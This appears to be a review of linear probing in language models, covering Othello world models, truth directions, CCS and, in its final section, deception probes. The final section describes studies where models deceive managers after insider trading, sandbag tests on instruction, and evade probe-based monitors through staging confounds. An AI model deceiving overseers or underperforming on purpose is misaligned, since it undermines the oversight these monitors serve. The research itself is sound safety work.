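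Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore relabelled the squares. A disc was "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. They used the same trained model as Li and colleagues, and their linear probes were wrong on only 0.4% of squares. The table gives the lowest error rate across layers in each paper.

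| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | – | 0.4% |

Relabelling took little work because a program did it. Hired annotators would have had to go through every position again. The failure of the first linear probes did not show which labels would work better. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, since black and white are the obvious categories for a person looking at a board.

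### Why the colour of a disc is not linear

The difference between the two results comes down to multiplying signs. For a square with a disc on it, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

```
c = m · t
```

Suppose a linear probe can read both m and t from the activation. To distinguish black from white, it needs a score that is positive for black and negative for white. Any score it can compute from m and t has the form am + bt + k, where a, b and k are constants.

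| Disc belongs to | About to move | m | t | Colour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player about to move | Black | +1 | +1 | Black | a + b + k |
| Player about to move | White | +1 | −1 | White | a − b + k |
| Opponent | Black | −1 | +1 | White | −a + b + k |
| Opponent | White | −1 | −1 | Black | −a − b + k |

The two scores for black discs add up to 2k, and so do the two scores for white discs. If the probe were always right, the first sum would be positive and the second negative, which is impossible because the sums are equal. More training data would not help, because this is the same problem as separating one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair with one straight line.

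A probe with a hidden layer can solve it with two hidden units per square. Write ReLU(x) for the function that returns x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

```
c = ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1
```

When m and t match, one of the two terms is 2 and the result is +1. When they differ, both terms are 0 and the result is −1. Nanda speculates that the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues computed something like this from two linear features.

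The argument also implies that a linear probe for colour should work if t is held fixed. Since c equals m on black's turns and −m on white's, the probes for the two cases should point in opposite directions. Nanda trained a separate probe on each set of positions. Each was nearly perfect on its own set, and their directions were close to negations of each other. With its output flipped, a probe from one set also worked fairly well on the other, though less well in the corners of the board. Pooling both sets under the labels black and white makes the two directions cancel.

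A linear probe could still read colour directly if the model stored the product m·t along a separate direction. The error rates suggest that Othello-GPT does not. About 47% of squares hold a disc, so a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on about 23.5% of squares. The two teams measured error rates of 20.4% and 25.0%.

### Later checks on the Othello result

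The probes' accuracy could still come from something simpler than the board. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by calculating how well one can predict the squares from who placed each disc, without working out which discs flipped. With the labels black, white and empty, this baseline reached 80% accuracy and the linear probe 74%, so the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks flips. With the labels mine, yours and empty, the baseline reached 81% and the linear probe 99%. That gap is much better evidence that the model tracks flips than the 99% alone, because a classifier that ignores flips could not reach 99%. The untrained baseline of Nanda and colleagues is less useful. Its accuracy was about 35%, well below the 62% they got by guessing the most common state of each square at each move, so the probe may have been badly fitted.

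The finding also holds for other models. In *MetaOthello*, a 2026 study of models trained on several variants of the game, linear probes for mine, yours and empty worked on every variant, though less well in early layers and in models trained on more than one variant. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites work that found a linear representation of the board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on Othello moves. Using a different method, it reports further evidence that such models learn the layout of the board.

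### Editing the board

Both teams tested whether Othello-GPT uses the board to choose its moves, because these accuracy figures don't show that it does. They changed the activations while the model was running. If the model uses the board, changing one disc in its activations should change its predictions to the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

Li and colleagues edited the activation with gradient descent, the method normally used to train a network's weights. They kept the weights of their nonlinear probe fixed and adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe's output matched the altered board. They edited the activation at the latest move, first in a middle layer and then in each later one, because information about the old board would otherwise still reach the later layers. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and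 counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edits. They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, for which the model can't have memorised the right answers, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

With a linear probe, the edit is a single addition:

```
x' = x + α d
```

Here x is the activation, d is the probe's direction for the state the researcher wants the square to have, and α sets the size of the change. Nanda and colleagues applied this change in every layer. When they changed the owner of a disc, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02. The nonlinear method averaged 0.12 and 0.11 errors on the same tests.

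The simpler edit is also stronger evidence about how the model works. Gradient descent can change an activation in any way that produces the desired probe output, including ways that have little to do with normal processing. Adding a vector moves the activation along one line that the researchers chose in advance. This still takes some tuning, because the edit has to cover enough layers, and the results of Nanda's first attempts on individual games depended on the size of the edit.

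The model probably uses more than the board to find legal moves. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found that the correct legal moves could be read from an earlier layer than the complete board could. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule might be enough. But editing the model's representation of the board still worked on late positions, where it reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11. The model may have several ways of finding legal moves, only some of which involve the board.

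They also trained probes on the same activations to detect whether the latest move had flipped a given disc. Subtracting the "flipped" direction reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, a smaller improvement than editing the board itself.

### Decodable information that a model does not use

A model uses a property if changing that property in the activations changes what the model does. Probes can decode the Othello board, and the model uses it, but probes can also decode many properties that models don't use.

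Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing a property instead of changing it. They worked with BERT, an older language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. First they trained a linear probe for the property. Then they removed the probe's direction from every activation:

```
x' = x − (x·u) u
```

where u is the direction scaled to length 1. A new probe can often still find the property along some other direction, so they trained another one, removed its direction too, and continued until a linear probe did no better than always giving the most common answer. Finally, they passed the remaining activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, since deleting any information can do damage.

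A probe could identify a word's part of speech, using 12 tags, with 92% accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues removed this information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 62%, while removing random directions only lowered it to 90%. A probe could also tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the most common answer. Removing that information slightly raised BERT's word prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much word prediction accuracy fell after removal.

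These tests concern only the last step of the model, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The result also depends on the task. The figures above are for words that were visible in BERT's input. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered performance by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, somewhat more than removing random directions did. Removing a direction can also delete properties correlated with the one being tested.

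*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) finds the same gap in much larger models. Ma and Rui studied whether language models plan rhymes in advance. They gave models the first line of a couplet, ending in a word such as "fright", and had them write the second. They then trained linear probes on the activation at the line break to predict the last word of the second line, which the model had not yet written. The labels came from the models' own completions of 1,000 couplets. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, these probes did clearly better than probes on the first words of the new line. This result alone does not show that all three models choose a rhyme at the line break and then write towards it.

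To test this, Ma and Rui ran each model on a second prompt with a different rhyme, such as "fear" in place of "fright". They copied the activation at the line break from that run into the original one and checked whether the new line rhymed with "fear". This technique, activation patching, needs no probe. Replacing the activations at the line break in every layer switched the rhyme in 67% of completions for Gemma-3-27B, but in only 1% for Qwen3-32B and 2% for Llama-3.1-70B. Replacing the activations at the rhyme word instead switched it in 75% to 85% of completions for all three. Qwen and Llama seem to attend back to the rhyme word when they generate the rhyme. A probe can also find the rhyme at the line break, but it may be there simply because attention copied it.

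As a check, Ma and Rui added difference-of-means vectors between rhyme families to the activations, much as Nanda and colleagues had edited the board. Adding them at the line break again changed the rhyme only in Gemma. The patching results come from five pairs of prompts, and in Gemma's best layer the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Qwen and Llama may still use the line break as a backup despite their near-zero results, because the original rhyme word was still in the text during the edit. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma normally uses the rhyme information at the line break or is affected by it only when someone inserts a different rhyme there.

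## True and false statements: how far one dataset reaches

No program can label every statement as true or false the way one can label every square of an Othello board, so researchers who want a truth probe start with statements that are easy to check, such as those about which country a city is in. A probe trained on these may learn truth in general or something that only holds for cities and countries. High accuracy on new city statements fits both possibilities, so they also have to test the probe on other kinds of statement.

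### Simple statements of fact

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built several small datasets of true and false statements, each from one template. The statements in one are about which country a city is in, in another about what Spanish words mean, and in a third about which of two numbers is larger, such as sixty-one and seventy-four. Other datasets contain statements negated with "not" or pairs of statements joined with "and" or "or". For each city, Marks and Tegmark wrote one true statement and one false one. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country was the right answer, so that statements ending in "China" would not be true more often than others. They limited "truth" to plain statements of fact, so "What country is Paris in? France" is a correct answer but has no truth value.

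The researchers studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and used activation patching to decide where to attach the probes. They gave the model a false statement about Chicago to label as true or false, and copied in activations from a true statement about Toronto. Copying the activations at the end of the statement, including the full stop, shifted the model's answer, so they trained the probes on activations at the full stop.

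In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. The two datasets share almost no vocabulary, so the probes are unlikely to have relied on particular words. Garg checked another pair of datasets for this shortcut, using a classifier trained only on the wording of plain and negated city statements. It got 50% on negated translations, which is chance, while the published difference-of-means probes got 96% in the 13-billion-parameter model and 99% in the largest. Transfer was weaker in the 7-billion-parameter model, where the activations for number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the statement contained "eighty".

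Likelihood is a possible confound, as it was for grammar. Truth correlated with the probability that the largest model gave a statement at 0.95 for the plain translations and −0.89 for the negated ones. The second correlation is negative because, after "The city of Paris is not in", a model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely text from unlikely text. These worked on the plain translations but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. The truth probes therefore detect more than likelihood. They could still be detecting what people commonly believe, since all the statements are uncontroversial.

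### Why negated statements matter

Earlier truth probes had failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model might represent both truth and how closely two things are associated. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let a be +1 if the city and country belong together and −1 if they don't. "Paris is in France" has t = 1 and a = 1, while "Paris is not in France" has t = −1 and a = 1. In plain statements a always equals t, and in negated ones it always equals −t. A probe with the score αt + βa therefore gives

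```
plain statements:     (α + β) t
negated statements:   (α − β) t
```

If β is larger than α and both are positive, the probe classifies every plain statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements fixes this for a difference-of-means probe. Half the true statements then have a = 1 and half have a = −1, as do the false ones, so the confound, association, averages out. The same kind of cancellation was harmful in Othello, where pooling black's and white's turns removed the signal that the probe needed.

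Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this failure in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on plain city statements were almost perfect on new plain statements. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements. A researcher with only plain statements could not have told which layers had probes that also worked on negated ones.

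Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. They added each probe's direction to the activations of false translation statements and measured how far the output shifted towards labelling them true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels the false statements as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with probes trained on plain city statements, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77. Adding negated statements to the training data raised these scores to 0.33 and 0.85. The two methods had classified the translations with about equal accuracy, so accuracy was a poor guide to which direction the model uses.

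The number comparisons complicate this account. Training on "smaller than" as well as "larger than" statements made the probes more accurate on translations but reduced the effect of adding the difference-of-means direction from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark have no explanation for this.

### Harder statements on the same subject

A probe can fail on new statements even when the subject stays the same. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. These statements require the same facts as the simple dataset, but probes trained on the simple statements did much worse on them. Training on an easier counting task with two cities did not help, giving an AUROC of 0.57. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so a different direction partly separated the true statements from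 the false ones.

At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, transferred better to statements about cities than to harder arithmetic. Its average AUROC was 0.96 on simple, negated and joined city statements, but it did much worse on equations with two operations and worse still on those with three.

One possible reason is that the model has not solved the harder equations by the time it reaches the full stop, in which case no probe could find the answer there. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so their results don't settle this. The harder statements were also longer, which may also have mattered, but length can't fully explain the result on the counting task, since a new probe did fairly well on it.

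Changing the prompt can also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the new truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to the old ones. Probes trained with this kind of instruction also transferred better from arithmetic to simple facts, with an average AUROC of 1.0 for one-operation equations, but they still failed on the harder tasks.

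Probes transfer better when the type of truth changes but the statements stay simple. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. (The same probes were close to chance on two kinds of lying, which is a different question from falsehood.) Whether a probe trained on statements about cities works on a new statement may therefore depend more on how much work the new statement takes to check than on its subject.

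### Labelling answers instead of statements

Many truth probes have the more practical purpose of warning users when a chatbot's answer is wrong. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested such probes on three models of up to eight billion parameters. The models answered questions from seven datasets, and a language model labelled each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. The researchers then trained a probe for each dataset on activations at the end of the answers.

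Probes trained on general-knowledge questions transferred to other general-knowledge datasets, but not well to biology questions or mathematical word problems. Probes trained on biology questions or word problems also transferred poorly. Azizian and colleagues conclude that a model has several task-specific "geometries of truth".

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with a different kind of label. They took the activation at the end of each question, before the model had written anything, and labelled it by whether the answer that followed was correct. They trained difference-of-means probes on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, for six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

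These probes also predicted success on questions about the locations of cities, the birth years of notable people, Olympic medals and simple sums. The researchers compared them with the models' stated confidence and with classifiers that used only a numerical summary of the question's text. One of those classifiers did slightly better than the probe on trivia, but the probe transferred better, with an AUROC 10 to 22 points above the best alternative on birth years and 4 to 15 points above it on medals. Neither the probes nor the alternatives predicted success well on GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematical word problems.

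Training on more trivia questions didn't help the probe with GSM8K, where its performance stayed near chance at every training set size. On the knowledge datasets, the probe performed well with only 160 trivia questions, and with 2,560 it matched the result from all 48,540.

The table compares the three kinds of label.

| Source | What the label describes | Where the probe reads | Where it transferred | Where it failed or was weak |
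|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | A statement that the researchers wrote | End of the statement | Other simple facts, in larger models | Some statements with "not", if trained without them |
| Azizian and colleagues | An answer the model has given | End of the answer | Other general-knowledge questions | Biology, mathematical word problems |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | An answer the model is about to give | End of the question | Cities, birth years, medals, simple sums | GSM8K |

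The label for "Paris is in France" is the same for every model, but the label for a question depends on whether the particular model answered it correctly. The wrong answers in the second and third rows are also the model's own mistakes. If a model represents a wrong answer as true, a probe that reads this representation perfectly will disagree with the label. A probe for correct answers therefore needs some other signal, and uncertainty is a plausible one. Consistent with this, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that some models answered "I don't know" without being told that they could, and that how often they did so was strongly related to the probe's score.

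This difference does not fully explain why the two studies of answers reach such different conclusions. A probe that reads only the question may fail on GSM8K because the model has not yet done the calculation, but Azizian and colleagues' probes read the end of the answer and also failed to transfer to mathematics. The results conflict less than the conclusions do, since in both studies probes transferred between general-knowledge datasets and failed on mathematical word problems.

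### When different directions give the same answers

Azizian and colleagues base part of their case on the cosines between probe directions. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, which they loosely describe as nearly orthogonal. Two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of their main model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.4 would be a considerable overlap. Cosines also explained only about a third of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.35). *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) has stronger evidence of separate directions. It compares probes for general science, biology and common misconceptions in five models, and no pair has a cosine above 0.31.

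Even a low cosine does not prove that two probes will disagree. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a probe's weights on the latter have little effect on its scores. Ying and colleagues therefore used a measure that takes this variation into account. For probe directions w and v, and the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations, it is

```
wᵀΣv / √( wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv )
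```

The measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose the probes have weights w = (1, 3) and v = (1, −3), which have a cosine of −0.8 and so point in largely opposite directions. Suppose also that the first entry of the activations has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. The correlation between the scores is then (1 − 0.09) / (1 + 0.09), or about 0.83. The probes mostly agree because their weights differ only on the second entry, which varies little.

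In Ying and colleagues' data, this measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It helps researchers understand why a probe transferred, but it does not save any labelling, because calculating it requires a probe trained on labels from the new dataset.

### Combining datasets

If one dataset covers too little, the obvious remedy is to train on several. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) first tests probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across eight models, these probes had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. On a fourth, HaluEval, their AUROCs were 0.18 to 0.47, although a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99.

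Training a probe on three datasets considerably improved its results on a fourth in the five instruction-tuned models. For Mistral 7B, the gains over training on TruthfulQA alone were 42 points on science questions and 33 on common-sense questions. Models from the older GPT-2 family gained at most about 5 points. Azizian and colleagues had less success when they trained on six of their datasets and tested on the seventh. The results were still well below those of a probe trained on the seventh, and a more complex classifier with 16 small networks did no better.

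However, one linear probe trained on all seven datasets performed almost as well as the seven separate probes. Ying and colleagues likewise found that a probe trained on all their datasets, including the two kinds of lying, worked about as well on each as the best individual probe. A direction that works across many tasks can therefore exist even when labels from only some of those tasks are not enough to find it.

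Ying and colleagues then looked for general and specific directions in the same model. They trained probes on all their types of truth together, removing each direction before training the next probe, as Elazar and colleagues had done with BERT. Each of the first five directions was accurate on every type. After removing four of them, the researchers trained new probes on one type at a time. These remained accurate on their own type but fell towards chance on the others. A probe trained on one type can use a general direction, a specific one or a mixture, because its labels fit both.

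The method of fitting matters less than the data. The blog post *How well do truth probes generalise?* compares eight methods on 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama 2 13B, with a separate probe for each combination, about 1,500 in all. In the middle and later layers, 36% of probes achieved more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the test dataset. The probe that generalised best, a difference of means trained on questions about the topics of encyclopaedia entries, averaged 93% by the same measure.

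These percentages are higher than plain accuracy would be because they are measured relative to the best probe's accuracy. On a yes-or-no dataset where the best probe is right 90% of the time, guessing scores 50/90, or 56%. The datasets came from three earlier papers, each with its own style of prompt, and clustering them by how well probes transferred between them grouped them by paper. At least some of the probes must have picked up the form of the question along with truth.

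Only linear discriminant analysis stood out. It starts from the difference of means and corrects it for how the training activations vary. It did better than the plain difference on the dataset it was trained on and worse on the others, so a correction fitted to one dataset can evidently be wrong for another.

### Contrast-consistent search

Labels for truth become harder to get as questions become harder for people to answer. In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which doesn't need these labels. It uses contrast pairs made from one question and its two possible answers, such as "Is the sky blue? Yes" and "Is the sky blue? No", one of which must be true.

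The probe gives probabilities p₁ and p₂ to the two versions, and training minimises the sum of two losses over all pairs:

```
consistency loss = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)²
confidence loss  = min(p₁, p₂)²
```

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. By itself, it would allow the probe to output 0.5 every time. The confidence loss rules this out, because it is zero only if one of the two probabilities is zero. Before training, the researcher has to remove the difference between texts that end in "Yes" and texts that end in "No". Otherwise a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the last word.

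A probe can bring these losses to zero without tracking truth. A probe that gives every true version 1 and every false version 0 has zero loss, but swapping the two probabilities in any one pair makes that answer wrong and leaves the loss at zero. With n pairs, 2ⁿ sets of answers have zero loss, and only one of them is right for every pair. With few pairs, a linear probe can come close to any of these sets, just as it can fit random labels. Even with many pairs, it could learn any linearly readable property that holds for one version in each pair and not the other, such as whether a particular person would say it.

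Reversing the correct probe's direction gives the one choice out of 2ⁿ that is wrong everywhere. CCS cannot distinguish this reversed probe from the correct one, so researchers usually check the probe on some labelled examples and flip it if it is right less than half the time. The method therefore still uses one bit of information from labels.

That flip also makes 50% the wrong baseline, because it turns a probe with random weights and 30% accuracy into one with 70%. In later experiments with two language models, random probes averaged 75% on some easy datasets after the flip. CCS reached roughly 95% in such cases, so it did find something that random probes mostly missed, but its advantage over them was smaller than a comparison with 50% suggests.

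The same experiments also tested whether CCS has more than one solution. In UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, training a second CCS probe orthogonal to the first lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%. Repeating this gave 20 mutually orthogonal probes, with only a slight further loss of accuracy. These are probably not 20 separate representations of truth, because removing the single direction given by the difference of means reduced both CCS and supervised probes to about 50% accuracy. In 1,024 dimensions, many orthogonal directions can each overlap a little with that one. Still, the result means that low loss and high accuracy are not enough to identify one direction as the model's belief.

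CCS can still produce a useful probe on well-chosen data. Marks and Tegmark tried it on pairs made of a statement and its negation, and in the larger models it transferred about as well as the supervised methods. Someone had to build those pairs so that exactly one statement in each was true.

### Separating truth from what the model says

A truth probe can also go wrong by learning to predict the model's output. If a model answers all the training questions correctly, "the statement is true" and "the model will call it true" have the same labels. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, separated the two by training models to give wrong answers in some contexts. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model answered correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and made systematic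 mistakes when the name was Bob. In addition problems, for example, the models learned to add one to the first digit of the correct sum when the prompt contained "Bob".

Mallen and Belrose trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output rather than the correct answer would reproduce Bob's mistakes. In the middle layers, the probes mostly still gave the correct answer, but in later layers some matched the output instead. Mallen and Belrose therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over chance was at least 95% of its best value across layers. This choice requires labels only for Alice's prompts.

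In the hardest test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions, where people could check the labels, and evaluated on Bob's hardest ones. The table gives the average AUROC for correct answers.

| Method | AUROC on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| The model's own output | 0.59 |
| Difference of means | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 |
| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | 0.66 |
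| CCS, trained on all questions | 0.61 |

The same models had an AUROC of 0.80 on hard questions when the prompt named Alice, so the probes recovered part of what the models could do. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between datasets. On addition, the difference-of-means probe reached 0.72 and the model's output only 0.30, while on science questions the two were about equal, at 0.91 and 0.92.

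The last row counts against trying to avoid labels. The main advantage of CCS was supposed to be that it can, in principle, train on questions that nobody can answer, but adding those questions here made it worse. The supervised probes did better with labels for only the easy questions.

Mallen and Belrose created Bob's mistakes by lightly fine-tuning pretrained models. The correct answers may have remained readable because the fine-tuning changed only how the models responded to one name. A model that learned a falsehood from its original training data might have no representation of the correct answer for a probe to find.

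## Deception and awareness of being tested: labels from staged situations

A model that gives a false answer may be lying or mistaken. Checking the answer against the facts doesn't show which, and researchers can't directly observe an intention to mislead. To train a probe for deception, they therefore instruct a model to lie or give it a reason to, then label the examples from the instruction or from a reading of the reply. They label examples for probes of whether a model is aware of being tested in much the same way. Because these labels describe situations the researchers arranged, a probe may learn to detect the arrangement instead of the model's deception or awareness.

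### Strategic deception in Llama

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research built deception probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They define strategic deception as an attempt to give users false beliefs in pursuit of a goal. They trained the probes using L2-regularised logistic regression on residual stream activations after layer 22 of 80, with each token's activation as one training example. A new reply's score is the average of the probe's scores for its tokens.

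Their first training set consists of contrast pairs. The user tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one version and a dishonest person in the other. In both versions, the researchers inserted the same true statement as the model's reply, such as one about the size of the blue whale. They dropped its last five tokens, so the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. The probe therefore trains on the same words in both versions, and the label depends only on the instruction before them. The dataset contains no actual deception, but the researchers hoped that the activations would differ because the model intends to finish the sentence differently.

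The second training set consists of short role-plays in which Llama plays a person with a reason to lie. In one, a student has handed in an assignment late because of poor planning, and the professor asks why. Llama wrote its own replies, and another language model, GPT-4o, graded them as honest, deceptive or ambiguous.

The researchers tested the first probe on the role-plays and on three other scenarios. The table leaves out the ambiguous replies.

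| Scenario | What the model does | Honest replies | Deceptive replies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Plays a person with a reason to lie | 84 | 203 | 0.964 |
| Insider trading, report | Reports to its manager on a trade it made with inside information | 669 | 336 | 0.999 |
| Insider trading, follow-up | Answers the manager's question about whether it knew beforehand | 24 | 630 | 0.974 |
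| Sandbagging | Deliberately gets some test questions wrong, as instructed | 511 | 420 | 0.983 |

Nobody tells the model to lie in the insider trading scenario. It works as a trading assistant under pressure to make profits and receives a tip about a merger. It makes the illegal trade in 25% of runs, and the researchers kept only those runs. The follow-up figure is less certain than the others because it is based on only 24 honest replies.

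A monitor for a deployed model would mostly process conversations that have nothing to do with deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore set the probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of Llama's replies to ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset. At that threshold, the probe flagged 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

The 1% applies only to ordinary requests. Honest replies in the test scenarios often scored above the threshold too, and the researchers suspect that the probe also responds to whether a scenario involves deception. It gave very high scores to honest confessions, such as an employee admitting they had exaggerated their part in a project, so it may track something close to morality. Averaging scores over tokens caused other mistakes. When the student invented a family emergency, the probe scored the lie as deceptive but the surrounding apology as honest, and the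 average fell just below the threshold. A probe two layers later caught almost none of the deceptive replies in either insider trading test, although it still ranked them above honest ones reasonably well.

GPT-4o did about as well as the probe just by reading the transcripts. Llama's deception was usually obvious from the text, and the model often wrote out its plan to deceive before replying. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think probes are promising but not yet a robust defence.

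### How a label can teach the staging

Suppose a probe's score is αd + βs. Here d is 1 for a deceptive reply and 0 for an honest one, and s is 1 if the text contains a cue from the staging, such as an instruction to be dishonest or a situation that rewards lying, and 0 otherwise. In the instructed pairs, the honest versions have d = 0 and s = 0, and the dishonest ones have d = 1 and s = 1 (if the model does intend to deceive). The probe separates them by α + β, so we can't tell from the labels whether the score comes from deception, the staging or both.

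| Reply | d | s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest reply in a scenario about deception | 0 | 1 | β |
| Deceptive reply in the same scenario | 1 | 1 | α + β |

The catch rate at 1% false positives compares the last row with the first. A probe with α = 0, which detects only the staging, could get a perfect catch rate. The AUROC compares the last row with the middle one, where the staging is the same, so it can exceed 0.5 only if the probe detects a difference between the replies. To show that the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues detects more than staging, its AUROCs are therefore better evidence than its catch rates. The high scores of honest replies suggest that β is also well above zero.

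The second probe, trained on the role-plays, fits this account. Lying is advantageous in every role-play, so s is 1 for both classes and can't help the probe separate them. This probe was much worse than the first at telling deceptive replies from ordinary chat. It was slightly better on the insider trading report but considerably worse on sandbagging, perhaps because sandbagging and the instructed pairs both involve an instruction to deceive.

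If a probe works in a scenario unlike those it was trained on, that is evidence against the worry about staging. A probe that had learned only to detect the instruction to be dishonest should fail on insider trading, where there is no such instruction, but the first probe scored 0.999 there.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested whether probes transfer between the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some prompts told the model to deceive. Others only gave it an incentive to do so, and a language model judged the replies to those. On spontaneous deception, a probe trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.981 for one trained on spontaneous deception. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so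 a probe that can find them also works on the obvious cases.

Transfer was much worse when the probe had to identify the kind of deception. A classifier trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty correctly labelled 99.5% of honest replies in the spontaneous set, but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. It had made no errors on other instructed replies, so testing it on the original dataset would not have revealed the problem.

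Successful transfer can rule out only cues that the new scenario lacks, so the probe may still be relying on cues that both scenarios share. The insider trading scenario has no instruction to lie, but it involves wrongdoing, and the deceptive replies leave out information that the honest ones mention. Luikham's "spontaneous" deception is also staged, since another language model wrote the scenarios to include a reason to deceive.

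### Kinds of lying absent from training

Later benchmarks covered a wider range of lies, and probes often failed to transfer to them. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B with the same honest and dishonest instructions and tested it on ten deception datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.689. Scores ranged from 0.984 on a game where the prompt tells the model to lie to 0.374, worse than guessing, on a dataset where the model is pressured to contradict facts it has learned. The probe scored 0.518 on sandbagging, where the Apollo probe had scored 0.983 on the much larger Llama model.

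Probes trained on each dataset's own labels had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A linear probe could therefore separate honest from deceptive replies in those nine, but training on the original labels had not found the right direction. These scores may overstate how well probes can detect deception, since a probe trained within one dataset can also use shortcuts specific to that dataset.

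Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, factual statements, layers and choices of tokens to find out what mattered most in training. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of factual statements only 2.5%. The researchers take this as a sign that the probes detect intent rather than content. One would also expect this result if the probes learned to recognise the staging, because the instructions create it.

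They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. Choosing the best of the resulting probes for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but doing so required labels from that dataset. A single probe chosen for its average performance reached only 0.721. Knowing the type of deception in advance helped somewhat. On synthetic datasets made for each type, the matching probe beat the original one in 12 of 16 cases, though it was among the three best probes in only 8.

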